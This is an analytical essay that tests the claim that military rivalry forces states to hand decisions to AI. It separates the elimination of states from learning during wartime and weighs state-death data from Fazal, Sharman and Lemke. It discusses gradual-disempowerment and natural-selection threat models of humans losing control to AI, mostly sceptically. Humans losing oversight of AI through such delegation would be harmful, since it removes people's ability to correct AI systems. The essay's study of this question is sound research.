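# How military rivalry pushes states to delegate to AI: elimination and wartime learning

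## The claim that rivalry forces states to hand control to AI

A state delegates to artificial intelligence (AI) when it lets a machine make a decision that a person used to make, even if someone can still stop the machine. The decision may be small, such as when a ship fires at an incoming missile, or large, such as how a government responds to an attack. Many writers on the risks of AI expect states to delegate more and more of these decisions, even against their own better judgement, because their rivals will. They argue that a state that keeps people in charge will be slower or weaker than one that does not, and will eventually have to delegate too or suffer for it.

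The argument explains why governments would hand control to AI even though they have armies, laws and strong reasons to hold on to power. Rivalry gives them a motive to do so even if they clearly see the danger.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to states in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how humans could slowly lose influence without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments serve their people tolerably well partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, so a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks a coup, or an uprising that they will not put down. A state that got its revenue and security from AI would no longer need its people for these things.

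The paper lists three incentives for states to hand control to AI, and rivalry comes first. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage" against states "willing to give more power to AI systems". The other two incentives are cheaper administration and tighter control, since an AI official does not take bribes, build a power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Neither requires a foreign rival. A government with no foreign enemies could automate its tax office to save money, or its police to ensure their loyalty, and that would not be evidence for the rivalry argument.

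Kulveit and colleagues drop the "might" in the paper's summary, where they write that decision-makers at every level who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". "Displaced" here covers a manager losing a job, a company going bankrupt and a country losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they become uncompetitive. Uncompetitive firms close, but Kulveit and colleagues do not say what the equivalent would be for a state, or how often it happens.

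Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. In a scenario he labels hypothetical, people cede more and more decisions to AI because of competition, "be it economic or national", and companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". His theoretical case rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three.

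In this argument, though, natural selection acts on AI systems, and states are only some of their users. An AI design can spread because armies and companies buy or copy it, without any user being eliminated. Internet Explorer, one of Hendrycks's own examples, was once the dominant web browser but lost out to Google's Chrome and was discontinued. Its maker, Microsoft, survived and built a new browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. If states behave like Microsoft, selection among AI systems could be intense while few states disappear.

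Both arguments fit a general theory that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls "military–economic adaptationism". The theory holds that people can choose freely how to use a technology at the local level, but economic and military competition narrow the choice, because any way of living needs resources and must withstand neighbours who may attack. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied to an old saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. He agreed that technology opens the door, but said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

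### What states would be handing over

Delegation comes in degrees, and the rivalry argument is more plausible for some than for others. The mildest is advice, where software ranks possible targets or drafts a plan and an officer decides. The officer has not formally delegated the decision, but one who always takes the advice has done so in practice. Kulveit and colleagues foresee something like this in civilian government, where politicians would keep the formal power to legislate while AI systems advised them on what to pass, how to word it and even what the existing law is.

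With more delegation, the machine picks out a target and a person approves each strike. Soldiers call this having a human "in the loop". A weapon with terminal guidance, which is software that steers it over the last stretch, also usually leaves the choice of target to a person. With still more delegation, the machine selects and fires by itself while a person watches and can only halt it.

Air and missile defence already comes close to handing control to AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s. The crew of a US Navy warship can switch on such a mode, and the system then detects and shoots down missiles that arrive too fast, or from too many directions, for people to handle.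 Scharre imagines that several decades from now a whole front could work this way, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another. Commanders would be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step into the play.

A force can move from one of these arrangements to the next without deciding to. Hendrycks describes how overseers check a system's outputs carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, somebody drops the checks in the name of efficiency. An army could keep a rule that a person must approve every strike even as people came to give that approval out of habit, so its written rules are a poor guide to how much it has delegated.

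States can adopt AI without giving up human control, but writers often treat evidence of adoption as if it settled the question of control. Kulveit and colleagues make their argument about rival states under a heading that mentions only "AI Adoption", and within two sentences they move from states adopting the technology to states giving it power. In Ukraine, Scharre put the number of drones at the front in the tens of thousands at least, but said that people controlled most of them remotely. Those drones are good evidence of how fast an army at war will adopt a new weapon, but little evidence of whether it will let the weapon choose whom to kill.

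The naval case supports the same conclusion. Armed forces have had automatic air defences for about four decades, but by Scharre's account they have rarely used the automatic modes in combat, and in 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in fratricide (hitting one's own side). He also rejects the phrase "arms race" for the contest between the United States and China. AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and he thinks the real competition is over which military's culture can put the technology to good use. A military could win that competition without its officers giving up control.

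The argument that adopting AI leads to loss of control also needs the premise that human decision-makers hold a force back. The usual reason given is speed. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to machines whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre takes the worry seriously and compares it to high-frequency trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and no human trader can intervene. The premise is plainly true when a missile is seconds away. It is much less obviously true of a decision to open a new front, where taking a day to think does little harm and a blunder may lose the war. Scharre himself suspects that people will be worth keeping in control of warfare even if AI surpasses them cognitively. States competing to win may therefore have reason to keep some decisions in human hands.

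### What would do the pushing

"Pressure", "disadvantage", "outcompeted" and "displaced" describe outcomes, but not how machines come to make decisions that people used to make. Dafoe, the most explicit of these authors, describes two very different processes. He told 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an edge from a technology, pressure on the others will "either force them to adopt" it or make them lose their resources to the fitter group.

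Suppose two states, Arland and Bresk, are equal in size. Before they go to war, machines make 80 of every 100 decisions to fire in Arland's army and 20 of every 100 in Bresk's. Arland wins within weeks and annexes Bresk. The average across surviving states rises from 50 to 80, although neither army has changed its methods. This is elimination, in which the mix of states changes because conquerors destroy or absorb some of them, while the survivors stay as they were.

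Suppose instead that the war stalls. Bresk's gunners find that their targets have moved by the time an officer approves a shot. A few batteries start to skip the approval and do better. After a year the general staff makes their practice the rule, which brings Bresk up to 80 as well. The average is again 80, but both states survive. This is within-war learning, a change in how an armed force fights, made during a war in response to results in that war.

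A formula to which Hendrycks appeals keeps the two apart. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is the share of decisions that a state delegates, and w is the number of successors it leaves, which is one if it survives and zero if a neighbour annexes it. Bars and the letter E stand for averages over the states that existed at the start, and Δ stands for a change. The first term, which contains the covariance of w and z, measures whether states that delegate more tend to survive. The second measures how delegation changes within the surviving states. When Arland annexes Bresk, the first term is 30 points and the second is zero. In the long war, the first is zero and the second is 30 points. The average rises from 50 to 80 in both cases, so it cannot be used on its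 own to tell them apart.

Elimination and within-war learning spread delegation under different conditions. Elimination requires that states die fairly often and that those that die are more attached to human control than the rest. Otherwise it will spread delegation slowly or not at all, however strong the advantage on the battlefield. Influential work by the economist Armen Alchian and the international-relations theorist Kenneth Waltz used roughly this kind of selection to explain the behavior of firms and states respectively. Within-war learning doesn't require any state to die, but the war has to outlast the learning cycle, which is the time from a result in battle to a changed method in use across the force. A three-week campaign can destroy a state before its army has time to use anything it has learned.

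The two mechanisms also have different remedies. An alliance that reliably protected small states from conquest would remove most of the pressure from elimination. It would reduce the pressure from learning much less, because an army that is sure its country will survive still wants to lose fewer soldiers. Scharre's remarks to Rodriguez fit learning better than elimination. He called what works on the battlefield "the ultimate arbiter", and said armed forces are conservative partly because they never really know what will work until they fight.

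Besides elimination and wartime learning, rivalry can change states between wars, through fear and imitation. Dafoe's favourite illustration is Japan. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought American steamships there, demonstrated their guns and promised to return with more. After some fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new regime that was determined to learn Western industry. Its leaders had seen what could happen to them, without being conquered by the United States or learning the lesson in a war with it. Dafoe grants that wars are rare and that much of competition's effect comes from people internalising the threat of war. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly designs its cities for fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, but held that claims that a country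 is losing ground to an adversary can still move its domestic politics towards reform.

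## How elimination would spread delegation

Economists worked out the logic of elimination before students of war did. By the middle of the 20th century, critics of standard theory had pointed out that managers do not, and often cannot, calculate which choice would earn the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the criticism. When the future is uncertain, each choice could turn out in many ways, so "maximise profit" is no guide to what a manager should do. But he argued that economists could still predict what firms would look like, because firms that happen to make money stay in business and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. A survivor's methods need only be better than its actual competitors', not the best possible. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners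 are loafing.

His main illustration is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict that everyone still moving will soon be on it. Those drivers will look far-sighted, although they were only lucky. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

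Alchian also imagines a survey in which every employer says he has not adjusted his workforce after a rise in wages. The average firm may still end up using less labour for each unit of capital, because firms that relied heavily on labour now have higher costs and more of them fail. Elimination would work on armies in the same way. Every general staff in the world could report that it had changed nothing, and machines could still be making a larger share of decisions than they had twenty years earlier.

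Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, traces Alchian's view of uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Kenneth Waltz applied the economists' argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), with states in place of firms and decline or destruction in place of bankruptcy. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, points out that Waltz's book cites neither Alchian nor the other economists who developed the idea, though he finds their influence unmistakable. Waltz wrote that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality", a line that Mearsheimer quotes in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). In Waltz's theory, states that follow successful practices rise to the top more often, and the others "fall by the wayside".

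Waltz also expected states to imitate successful rivals, which he called socialization. This differs from elimination because the imitating state changes its own methods.

Elimination appeals to proponents of the rivalry argument because it would spread delegation even if no government ever decided that delegation was wise. But it supports a narrower conclusion than many writers on AI draw. Alchian insisted that his theory predicted which types of firm would come to dominate, not what any particular firm would do, and Waltz likewise denied that his theory could predict a single state's foreign policy. Elimination therefore implies only that, if enough states are eliminated because they did not delegate, the remaining states will be those that did. It gives no reason to expect that the United States or China will delegate.

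### What must hold

Elimination can spread delegation only if states differ in how much they delegate, the difference affects which states survive, enough states are eliminated, and the survivors keep their methods.

Elimination can spread delegation only if states differ, because competition can favour only what somebody has already tried. Some states must therefore begin to delegate for another reason, such as saving money. Alchian separates the chance that somebody tries a way of organising from the chance that it survives once tried, and he warns that the two may be largely unrelated.

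Domestic politics can also delay the adoption of a useful military method for a long time. Rendall's example is nationalism, which made the armies of revolutionary and Napoleonic France much stronger. Monarchs elsewhere in Europe were wary of appealing to it because it threatened their own claim to rule, and they removed or sidelined people who tried. It became common only by the late 19th century, when governments had learned to use it to their advantage. Delegation could meet the same resistance if it threatened the officers and ministers who would have to approve it. It could also spread faster than its military value warrants because, as Kulveit and colleagues noted, an AI official builds no power base of its own.

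It is hard to establish whether delegation affects survival. Suppose that rich states delegate more than poor ones and also lose fewer wars. Delegation would then become more common as poor states were eliminated, even if it had no effect on the battlefield. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, describes how biologists avoid assuming that a trait survives because it is useful. Their default explanation is drift, in which a trait that makes no difference becomes more or less common by chance, and they abandon that explanation only when they have a credible account of what the trait does for its bearer.

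Geography is another rival explanation. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany conquered in the Second World War.

A method can be rare even if competition never eliminated it. Worker-managed firms, for example, are uncommon. Rendall cites evidence that people rarely start them, and that existing ones are no less productive than other firms and no quicker to fail. Similarly, if armies under close human control became rare, that alone would not show that war had eliminated them.

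Wars also destroy or spare whole states, strengths and weaknesses together. Rendall argues that democracies pass up some wars that would have made them more influential, yet they kept pace with the Soviet Union in the Cold War because their economies were much more productive. Likewise, a state that kept people in charge of its weapons might fight somewhat worse but still survive comfortably if it was richer or had better allies.

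Finally, the survivors have to stay roughly as they were. Genes provide this stability in biology. For states, Rendall suggests it may come from lasting material resources, institutions, and the beliefs about war and foreign policy that those institutions pass on. Some kinds of delegation look about as durable. An army that has trained a generation of officers to leave targeting to software, and has built its units around that, can't easily go back. But a warship's crew can turn an automatic mode on or off in a moment.

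If a threatened state can copy its enemy's methods in six months, it may do so and survive, and the two states will then no longer differ in those methods. The faster armed forces learn during a war, the fewer differences between states remain for elimination to act on.

### How much one death changes

The Price equation shows how little the elimination of a single state can change average delegation. Its elimination term is the covariance of w and z divided by the average of w, where z is still a state's degree of delegation, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Because conquerors grow, w is now a state's successor weight rather than just whether it survived. This weight is the state's size afterwards divided by its size before, so a state that has absorbed a neighbour of its own size has a weight of 2.

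In a group of ten equal-sized states, five delegate little (z = 0.2) and five delegate more (z = 0.6), so average delegation is 0.40. One of the low delegators is eliminated, and no other state takes its land. Its weight w is 0 and the other nine states' weights are 1, so the average weight is 0.9. Subtracting the product of the two averages from the average of w × z gives a covariance of 0.38 − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.02. Dividing this by the average weight gives a rise of 0.022 in average delegation, to 0.422.

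Now suppose that two of the surviving low delegators also move to 0.7 while fighting. Each rises by 0.5, so the average of w times Δz over the original ten states is 0.1, and dividing by 0.9 gives a further 0.111. The table compares these results with two other possible outcomes.

| What happens | Change from elimination | Change within survivors | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low delegator dies | +0.022 | 0 | 0.422 |
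| One low delegator dies and two others move to 0.7 | +0.022 | +0.111 | 0.533 |
| A high delegator absorbs a low one and counts double | +0.040 | 0 | 0.440 |
| One high delegator dies | −0.022 | 0 | 0.378 |

In this example, two armies that learn raise average delegation five times as much as one state that dies. If no survivor grew, four of the five low delegators would have to die for elimination alone to bring the average to 0.533. Even if all five died, the average would only reach 0.6, the highest level any state had tried. The two armies that learned reached 0.7.

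Conquest matters more when the victor keeps what it takes. Rendall observes that biologists measure how common a trait is by counting the organisms that carry it, but that in economics and international relations the size of the carrier matters too. Small shops outnumber Walmart branches, yet Walmart shapes the market. We can count states to find how many governments still keep people in charge, but we need to weight them by size to find what share of the world's military force machines control.

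Because the average is weighted by size, it can also rise when no state dies. Suppose one high delegator grows by half at the expense of a low delegator, which shrinks by half. The average rises to 0.42, nearly as much as after a death. The covariance term therefore includes any shift in size towards states that delegate more, so a historian would have to check whether a state had died before calling the shift elimination.

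### How long it would take

Suppose that delegating states never die, that no new states appear, and that a constant fraction d of the non-delegating states dies each year. The ratio of delegating to non-delegating states then doubles about every 0.69/d years. That is about 690 years at a death rate of 0.1% a year, 70 years at 1%, and 7 years at 10%.

Doubling the ratio of delegating to non-delegating states is only a modest change. If one state in ten delegates initially, nine in ten will do so after about 4,400 years at the lowest of these elimination rates and about 44 years at the highest. These times fall by half if delegating states also take over the territory of eliminated states and we measure shares of territory instead of numbers of states. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast, and they overstate how fast elimination would spread delegation because they assume that delegation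 protects a state perfectly.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how often states are eliminated, and Rendall notes that few are nowadays. At 0.1% a year, elimination could hardly matter to a technology that changes within a few years, because the advantage would move to another way of using AI long before elimination had sorted states by the first, like the petrol in Alchian's story. At 10% a year it would matter a great deal, but only if the rate lasted, since six years of war at that rate would not quite double the ratio.

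The economist Edith Penrose raised a similar objection about firms in 1952. She argued that nothing guarantees that more new firms will always appear than can survive, and that competition is clearly not so fierce that only the best-adapted remain. Rendall thinks the objection applies even more strongly to states, and adds that far more new states have appeared than old ones have died. New states also bring their own methods, which could outweigh any effect the deaths had on the average.

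Waltz replied that large firms in a market with few competitors also seldom go bankrupt, but their fortunes rise and fall, as do those of great powers. Rendall calls this a good reply but points out that it shifts the argument from survival to rank. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all stopped competing as great powers but continued to exist, and Sweden then had about three centuries of relative calm.

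If elimination means losing rank rather than being conquered, the claim that rivalry forces states to delegate is weaker. A government that expects conquest if it keeps people in charge has almost no choice but to delegate, while one that expects to become a second-rank power can still refuse, though perhaps reluctantly. Some governments might rather end up like Sweden, which stopped being a great power, than like Germany, which fought two world wars. The states that stayed at the top might still be the ones that delegated, so control of the most powerful militaries could pass to machines even if many smaller countries kept people in charge of theirs.

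### When chance decides who survives

The arithmetic so far assumes that states are eliminated because they fail to delegate, but luck also affects who wins wars. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how long luck alone can keep a player in a game. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concludes that one cannot infer a firm's skill from its long life without knowing how many firms started out, and how often and how heavily each of them gambled. The same caution applies to a state that has survived for centuries.

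In a large market, bad luck ruins some good firms and good luck saves some bad ones, but across thousands of firms the better methods still spread. Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that chance plays a bigger part in the evolution of the international system than in other areas of policy. One reason is that there are too few states for good and bad luck to average out.

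Even if delegating gives states a large advantage in war, a handful of decisive wars could easily eliminate more states that delegate than states that don't. If a delegating state has a 60% chance of beating a non-delegating one, which is a large advantage, and the loser of each war is eliminated, there is still about a 32% chance after five such wars that more delegating states have been eliminated than non-delegating ones. After 101 wars, the chance is about 2%.

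Bendor and Shapiro's other reasons concern armies and the international system. Armed forces are tightly integrated organisations, so a small accident at the bottom can affect the whole. An army whose units all depend on one plan may lose a campaign because a single column arrives late, whereas a chain of shops can lose a branch to a flood and carry on. The international system is also anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states, and no court will make a winner return what it gained by luck. Bendor and Shapiro argue that this anarchy amplifies the effect of such shocks.

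Chance also slows the spread of delegation through elimination, because the speed depends on the difference between the death rates of delegating and non-delegating states. If 1% of non-delegating states die each year and no delegating states do, the ratio of delegating to non-delegating states doubles in about 70 years. If chance narrows the gap, so that 0.6% of non-delegating states and 0.4% of delegating states die each year, doubling takes about 350 years.

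Delegation might make armies more exposed to accidents of this kind. Thousands of officers who each judge targets will make different mistakes, many of which stay local. If an army runs the same targeting software in every unit, every unit shares its faults, and an enemy who finds one can exploit it across the whole front. Such an army could fight better most of the time and still lose a decisive war. If that defeat destroyed its state, elimination would leave the world with less delegation than before.

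## What the record of state death shows

Scholars of international relations long assumed that states put survival first, but nobody had systematically counted how many fail to survive until Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, set out to do so. She treats a state as dead when it formally loses control over its foreign policy, and Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, later used the same test. A state can die violently, through conquest or prolonged occupation, or by merging with another state or breaking up. Coups and the loss of a province do not count as state death.

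Her sample comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. The project's list of states includes any member of the League of Nations or the United Nations, however small. Any other state needs both diplomatic recognition and at least half a million people.

The totals differ between Fazal's publications. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of unsigned study notes on her article, gives 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Fazal (2008) revised the list for the book that followed, *State Death*, and counted 66 deaths among 207 states, 50 of them violent. The number 50 is therefore easy to misquote, because it covers all deaths in the article but only violent ones in the book. The book's publisher adds that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. That share is higher than for the full list because most states joined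 the standard list later, and nine of its 23 members in 1816 were German and Italian states that had become part of Germany or Italy by 1871.

### Which states died

To find out what made death more likely, Fazal used event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates a state's hazard, which is roughly its chance of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. In simplified form the model is:

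h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁·buffer + b₂·post-1945 + b₃·power + b₄·allies)

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard that all states share, and the method fits the weights b₁ to b₄ to the data. Raising e to the power of a weight gives a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means a state with that feature has twice the risk each year as a state without it, and a ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, had about 2.4 times the yearly risk of violent death of comparable states elsewhere, according to Knowt's notes. Fazal found no statistically significant effect of power or alliances. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, when the risk for all states fell to about 6% of its earlier level.

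Buffer states die, she argues, because the rivals on either side can't trust each other to leave them alone, though each might be content to do so. Whoever moves second loses the territory and faces a stronger enemy, so both have a reason to move first. Poland is her leading example. Russia and Prussia partitioned it in 1772, 1793 and 1795, and Austria joined them the first and last time. Military reform did not save it. The Polish parliament voted to enlarge the army in 1788 and passed a new constitution in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year.

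Location also helps to explain why Hanover, a German kingdom between the two halves of Prussia, did not survive. In June 1866 its army beat a Prussian force at Langensalza, but more Prussian troops surrounded it and it surrendered two days later. Prussia then annexed the kingdom. Austria lost the main battle of the same war but remained a great power. Prussia had more use for Hanover's land than for Austria's, so historians who had only a list of surviving states might wrongly conclude that Austria's army had been better than Hanover's.

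Fazal's finding about power is some evidence against the claim that rivalry eliminates states that fight badly, but it does not test that claim directly. Her measure of power is an index of population, urban population, steel output, energy use, military spending and number of soldiers. It measures the resources a state can fight with, and captures almost nothing about how the state uses them. In 1940 France had a large army and plenty of tanks, but Germany defeated it in six weeks, largely by using similar equipment better. An index of resources misses that difference, and would also miss a difference in how much two armies delegate to machines.

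Powerful states also take on more dangerous enemies, which hides some of the protection that power gives. Germany in 1945 was among the strongest states on the list, and its enemies occupied all of it. Even so, if a large advantage in resources has so little visible effect on survival, a moderate advantage from faster decisions would probably have little visible effect too.

Sharman (2015), in *War, Selection, and Micro-States*, found that only 15 of the 50 conquered states permanently lost their independence. Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands lost theirs in 1940 and regained it within five years, and Kuwait lost its independence for about seven months in 1990 and 1991. Sharman puts a state's yearly chance of dying permanently at less than one in a thousand, compared with more than one in ten for American firms. Alchian's argument about firms therefore does not carry over easily to states.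 At Sharman's rate, the ratio of delegating to non-delegating states would take about seven centuries to double.

Sharman's rate counts only permanent deaths. Counting all 50 conquests as permanent would raise it a little more than threefold, still far below one in a hundred. The narrower count might seem to favour the sceptic, since it leaves out states that return from occupation, and these may return with different methods. The Allies, for example, rewrote the institutions of West Germany and Japan before either had an army again. But both states survived, and elimination is supposed to work without surviving states changing their methods.

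The two-century average also understates the danger states faced before 1945. The standard list included about 40 states on average between 1816 and 1945. If all 50 violent deaths fell in those 130 years, about 1% of states died violently each year, which would make elimination slow but not negligible.

### Polities missing from the list

The standard list of states omits most of the kingdoms and empires that Europeans conquered in Africa and Asia, because before 1920 a state usually had to host diplomats from both Britain and France to qualify. Their conquest is therefore missing from the count of state deaths.

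Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, found that these polities were much less likely to become colonies if the Western powers recognised them as sovereign.

The unrecognised polities are much better evidence for elimination than the states on the standard list. Many of them fell to armies with better weapons and organisation. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 11,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in Sudan and lost about 50 of its own. The conquerors kept the land, so European methods of government and war came to cover a much larger share of the world. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt describes a European form of state that displaced its rivals in Europe and was then transplanted across the globe.

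Strang argues that the balance of military power cannot easily account for such large differences in stability, and that the Western states formed a community whose members treated each other quite differently from outsiders. Some cases support him. Honduras and Paraguay were weak, but they were recognised republics and nobody colonised them. The Sikh empire in the Punjab had a large army with modern guns, drilled by veterans of Napoleon's wars, and Britain annexed it in 1849.

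Recognition and strength are hard to separate, however, because Europeans were more willing to recognise governments they could not easily defeat. Ethiopia beat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 with imported rifles and artillery, and within a year Italy had acknowledged its independence. That recognition, won through military strength, then gave Ethiopia some protection. Strang's evidence suggests that military weakness was far more dangerous for outsiders than for members, so elimination could still have played some role among outsiders.

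The newer list in Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) tries to include outsiders of every kind by adding "territorial contenders", which are groups that govern a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. Examples are Somaliland and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its own country. With these cases included, Lemke still finds no relation between a state's strength and its death, and states that win their conflicts do not survive longer. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of the book, also finds strong support for Fazal's claim about buffer states. Buffer states die more often than other states, partly because they lose more wars.

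In a short review of the book, Gleditsch lists among its findings that defeat raises a state's risk of death. This can be true alongside the finding on victory. If losing a war is dangerous and winning one is no safer than staying at peace, the best way to survive is to avoid the war. A state that delegates in order to win would gain little safety from victory unless it would otherwise have lost.

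Lemke's wide definition includes deaths that have little to do with military rivalry between states. He counts Somalia as dying in 1991, when its government collapsed and no foreign conqueror replaced it. He also counts cases in which a territorial contender takes over the government, a choice Gleditsch calls unconventional. Because so many of these deaths come from civil war, the weak link between strength and survival in Lemke's data is less informative about competition between states than it first appears.

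### Early modern Europe

If elimination ever remade a system of states, it most likely did so in early modern Europe. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units there around 1500 and about 25 by 1900. In his account, war caused much of this decline. Larger armies and heavier guns cost more than most rulers could pay, and those who could not raise the money lost their lands to those who could.

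A fall from 500 units to 25 over 400 years is a net loss of about 0.75% a year, which is close to the table's upper estimate for the standard list before 1945.

| Group | What counts as a death | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| States since 1816, from Sharman | Conquest from which the state never returned | Under 0.1% |
| States on the standard list, 1816–1945 | Any violent death, assuming all 50 fell before 1945 | About 1% |
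| European polities, 1500–1900, from Tilly | Net fall in number, by any cause | About 0.75% |
| American firms, from Sharman | Going out of business | Over 10% |

So even in the best case for elimination, the process took centuries, and the surviving states also changed profoundly. France and Prussia built their standing armies, regular taxes and large bureaucracies after 1500, under the strain of war. Tilly's best-known line, that war made the state and the state made war, mostly describes change within surviving states.

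Abramson (2017) questions how much war determined which states survived. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, he assembled data on every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones continued to do well long after the military changes that should have eliminated them. Where towns grew rich, political authority stayed divided among many small states. To test whether trade caused this division, rather than small states being better at growing towns, he used random variation in climate, which affected how large a town could be fed but was unrelated to politics. Small independent states formed more often where the climate could support larger towns. A rich town could hire soldiers or build walls, so its wealth made up for its small size.

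Tilly's total and Abramson's finding are consistent if the small states died late. Abramson's data end in 1790, and in 1803 a single settlement abolished more than a hundred small territories of the Holy Roman Empire. France had beaten the Empire and taken the land west of the Rhine, and the German princes who lost land there received church territories and free cities as compensation. Those places had survived three centuries of gunpowder warfare, and their own military methods had little to do with their abolition.

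### The end of Nagorno-Karabakh

The recent death of Nagorno-Karabakh looks at first like elimination by new technology. This mainly Armenian region broke away from Azerbaijan as the Soviet Union collapsed and governed itself for about three decades. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. These weapons destroyed much of the Armenian side's armour and air defence, and in 44 days Azerbaijan took back most of the land it had lost in the 1990s. It attacked again in September 2023, and the local authorities surrendered within about a day. Almost the entire Armenian population fled, and the republic formally ceased to exist on 1 January 2024.

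Military lag explains much of the 2020 defeat, but it explains the republic's end less well, because the republic survived that defeat by nearly three years. Russia had brokered the ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. By 2023, Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, Azerbaijan had blockaded the region for months, and the peacekeepers did not stop the final attack.

Armenia's troops fought beside Karabakh's in the 2020 war, with much the same equipment and against the same drones, and they lost too. But Armenia, a member of the United Nations, still exists. No UN member had recognised Karabakh, not even Armenia. Governments rarely recognise a breakaway region unless the country it left does so first, partly because many of them fear losing regions of their own. So when Azerbaijan took Karabakh, most governments saw it as recovering its own territory.

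Size also mattered, since Karabakh had fewer than 150,000 people and Azerbaijan about 10 million. Small and unrecognized, the region depended on outside protection, and once it lost that protection it might well have fallen even if its army had had the latest drones. The case fits Strang's pattern better than it fits an explanation based on technology. It also offers little evidence about delegation to AI, because crews on the ground flew the Turkish drones and chose their targets.

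### If AI made conquest cheap again

These death rates come from a world without advanced AI, and they could mislead if AI makes conquest easier or harder. State deaths come in bursts. An observer in 1937 who relied on the previous century's average would have expected perhaps one or two deaths in the next four years. Between 1938 and 1941, more than a dozen European states lost their independence to Germany, Italy or the Soviet Union. A large lead in military AI might start another burst, and the victims would probably be the states that had delegated least.

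The conquests of 1938 to 1941 did not last. A coalition with far more resources defeated Germany and Italy, and most of the states they had conquered were independent again by the end of 1945. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not regain independence until 1991. Elimination matters only if a conqueror with better AI also holds the territory it takes, perhaps for decades, against all the states it has frightened.

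Occupying a country is often harder than defeating its army. The United States and its allies took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, and American troops then stayed for more than eight years without the United States annexing the country. AI that only won battles faster would have shortened the invasion but not the occupation. But AI could also make occupation easier. Kulveit and colleagues argued that rulers depend on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. An occupier depends on them at least as much, and machines that watched the population and put down resistance would reduce that dependence.

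Economists and political scientists disagree about whether a modern economy is worth conquering. Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), found that ruthless occupiers extracted a great deal from industrial societies, as Germany did from western Europe in the Second World War. Stephen Brooks replied in 1999 that production now spans many countries, so a conqueror of one advanced country captures only part of what made it rich. If AI did most of the work in an economy, the most valuable things to seize might be power stations and data centres, which need less cooperation from local people. That would strengthen Liberman's argument, though a conqueror would still need imported chips and spare parts.

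Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason to doubt that AI would revive conquest among the great powers. The United States, Russia and China can each destroy an invader's cities even after losing every battle on the ground. AI could weaken this protection if it helped an attacker find missile submarines and mobile launchers, but the attacker would have to find almost all of them at once and be sure it had. As long as deterrence holds, a revival of conquest would mainly threaten smaller states without nuclear weapons. Conquering them could change how many governments keep people in charge but hardly affect how the largest armed forces make decisions.

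Fazal considers the norm against conquest the main reason that violent state death became rare. She argues that the United States has upheld it since 1945 and that conquest may become common again if American power or preferences shift. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of Lemke's book, tests the argument using only the developing world. State death did become less likely there after 1945, but only for territorial contenders, which the norm is not supposed to protect. The chapter does not reproduce Fazal's result for recognised states. This may mean that the post-1945 drop among recognised states was largely the end of a European problem, in which case the norm has prevented fewer conquests than its defenders suppose.

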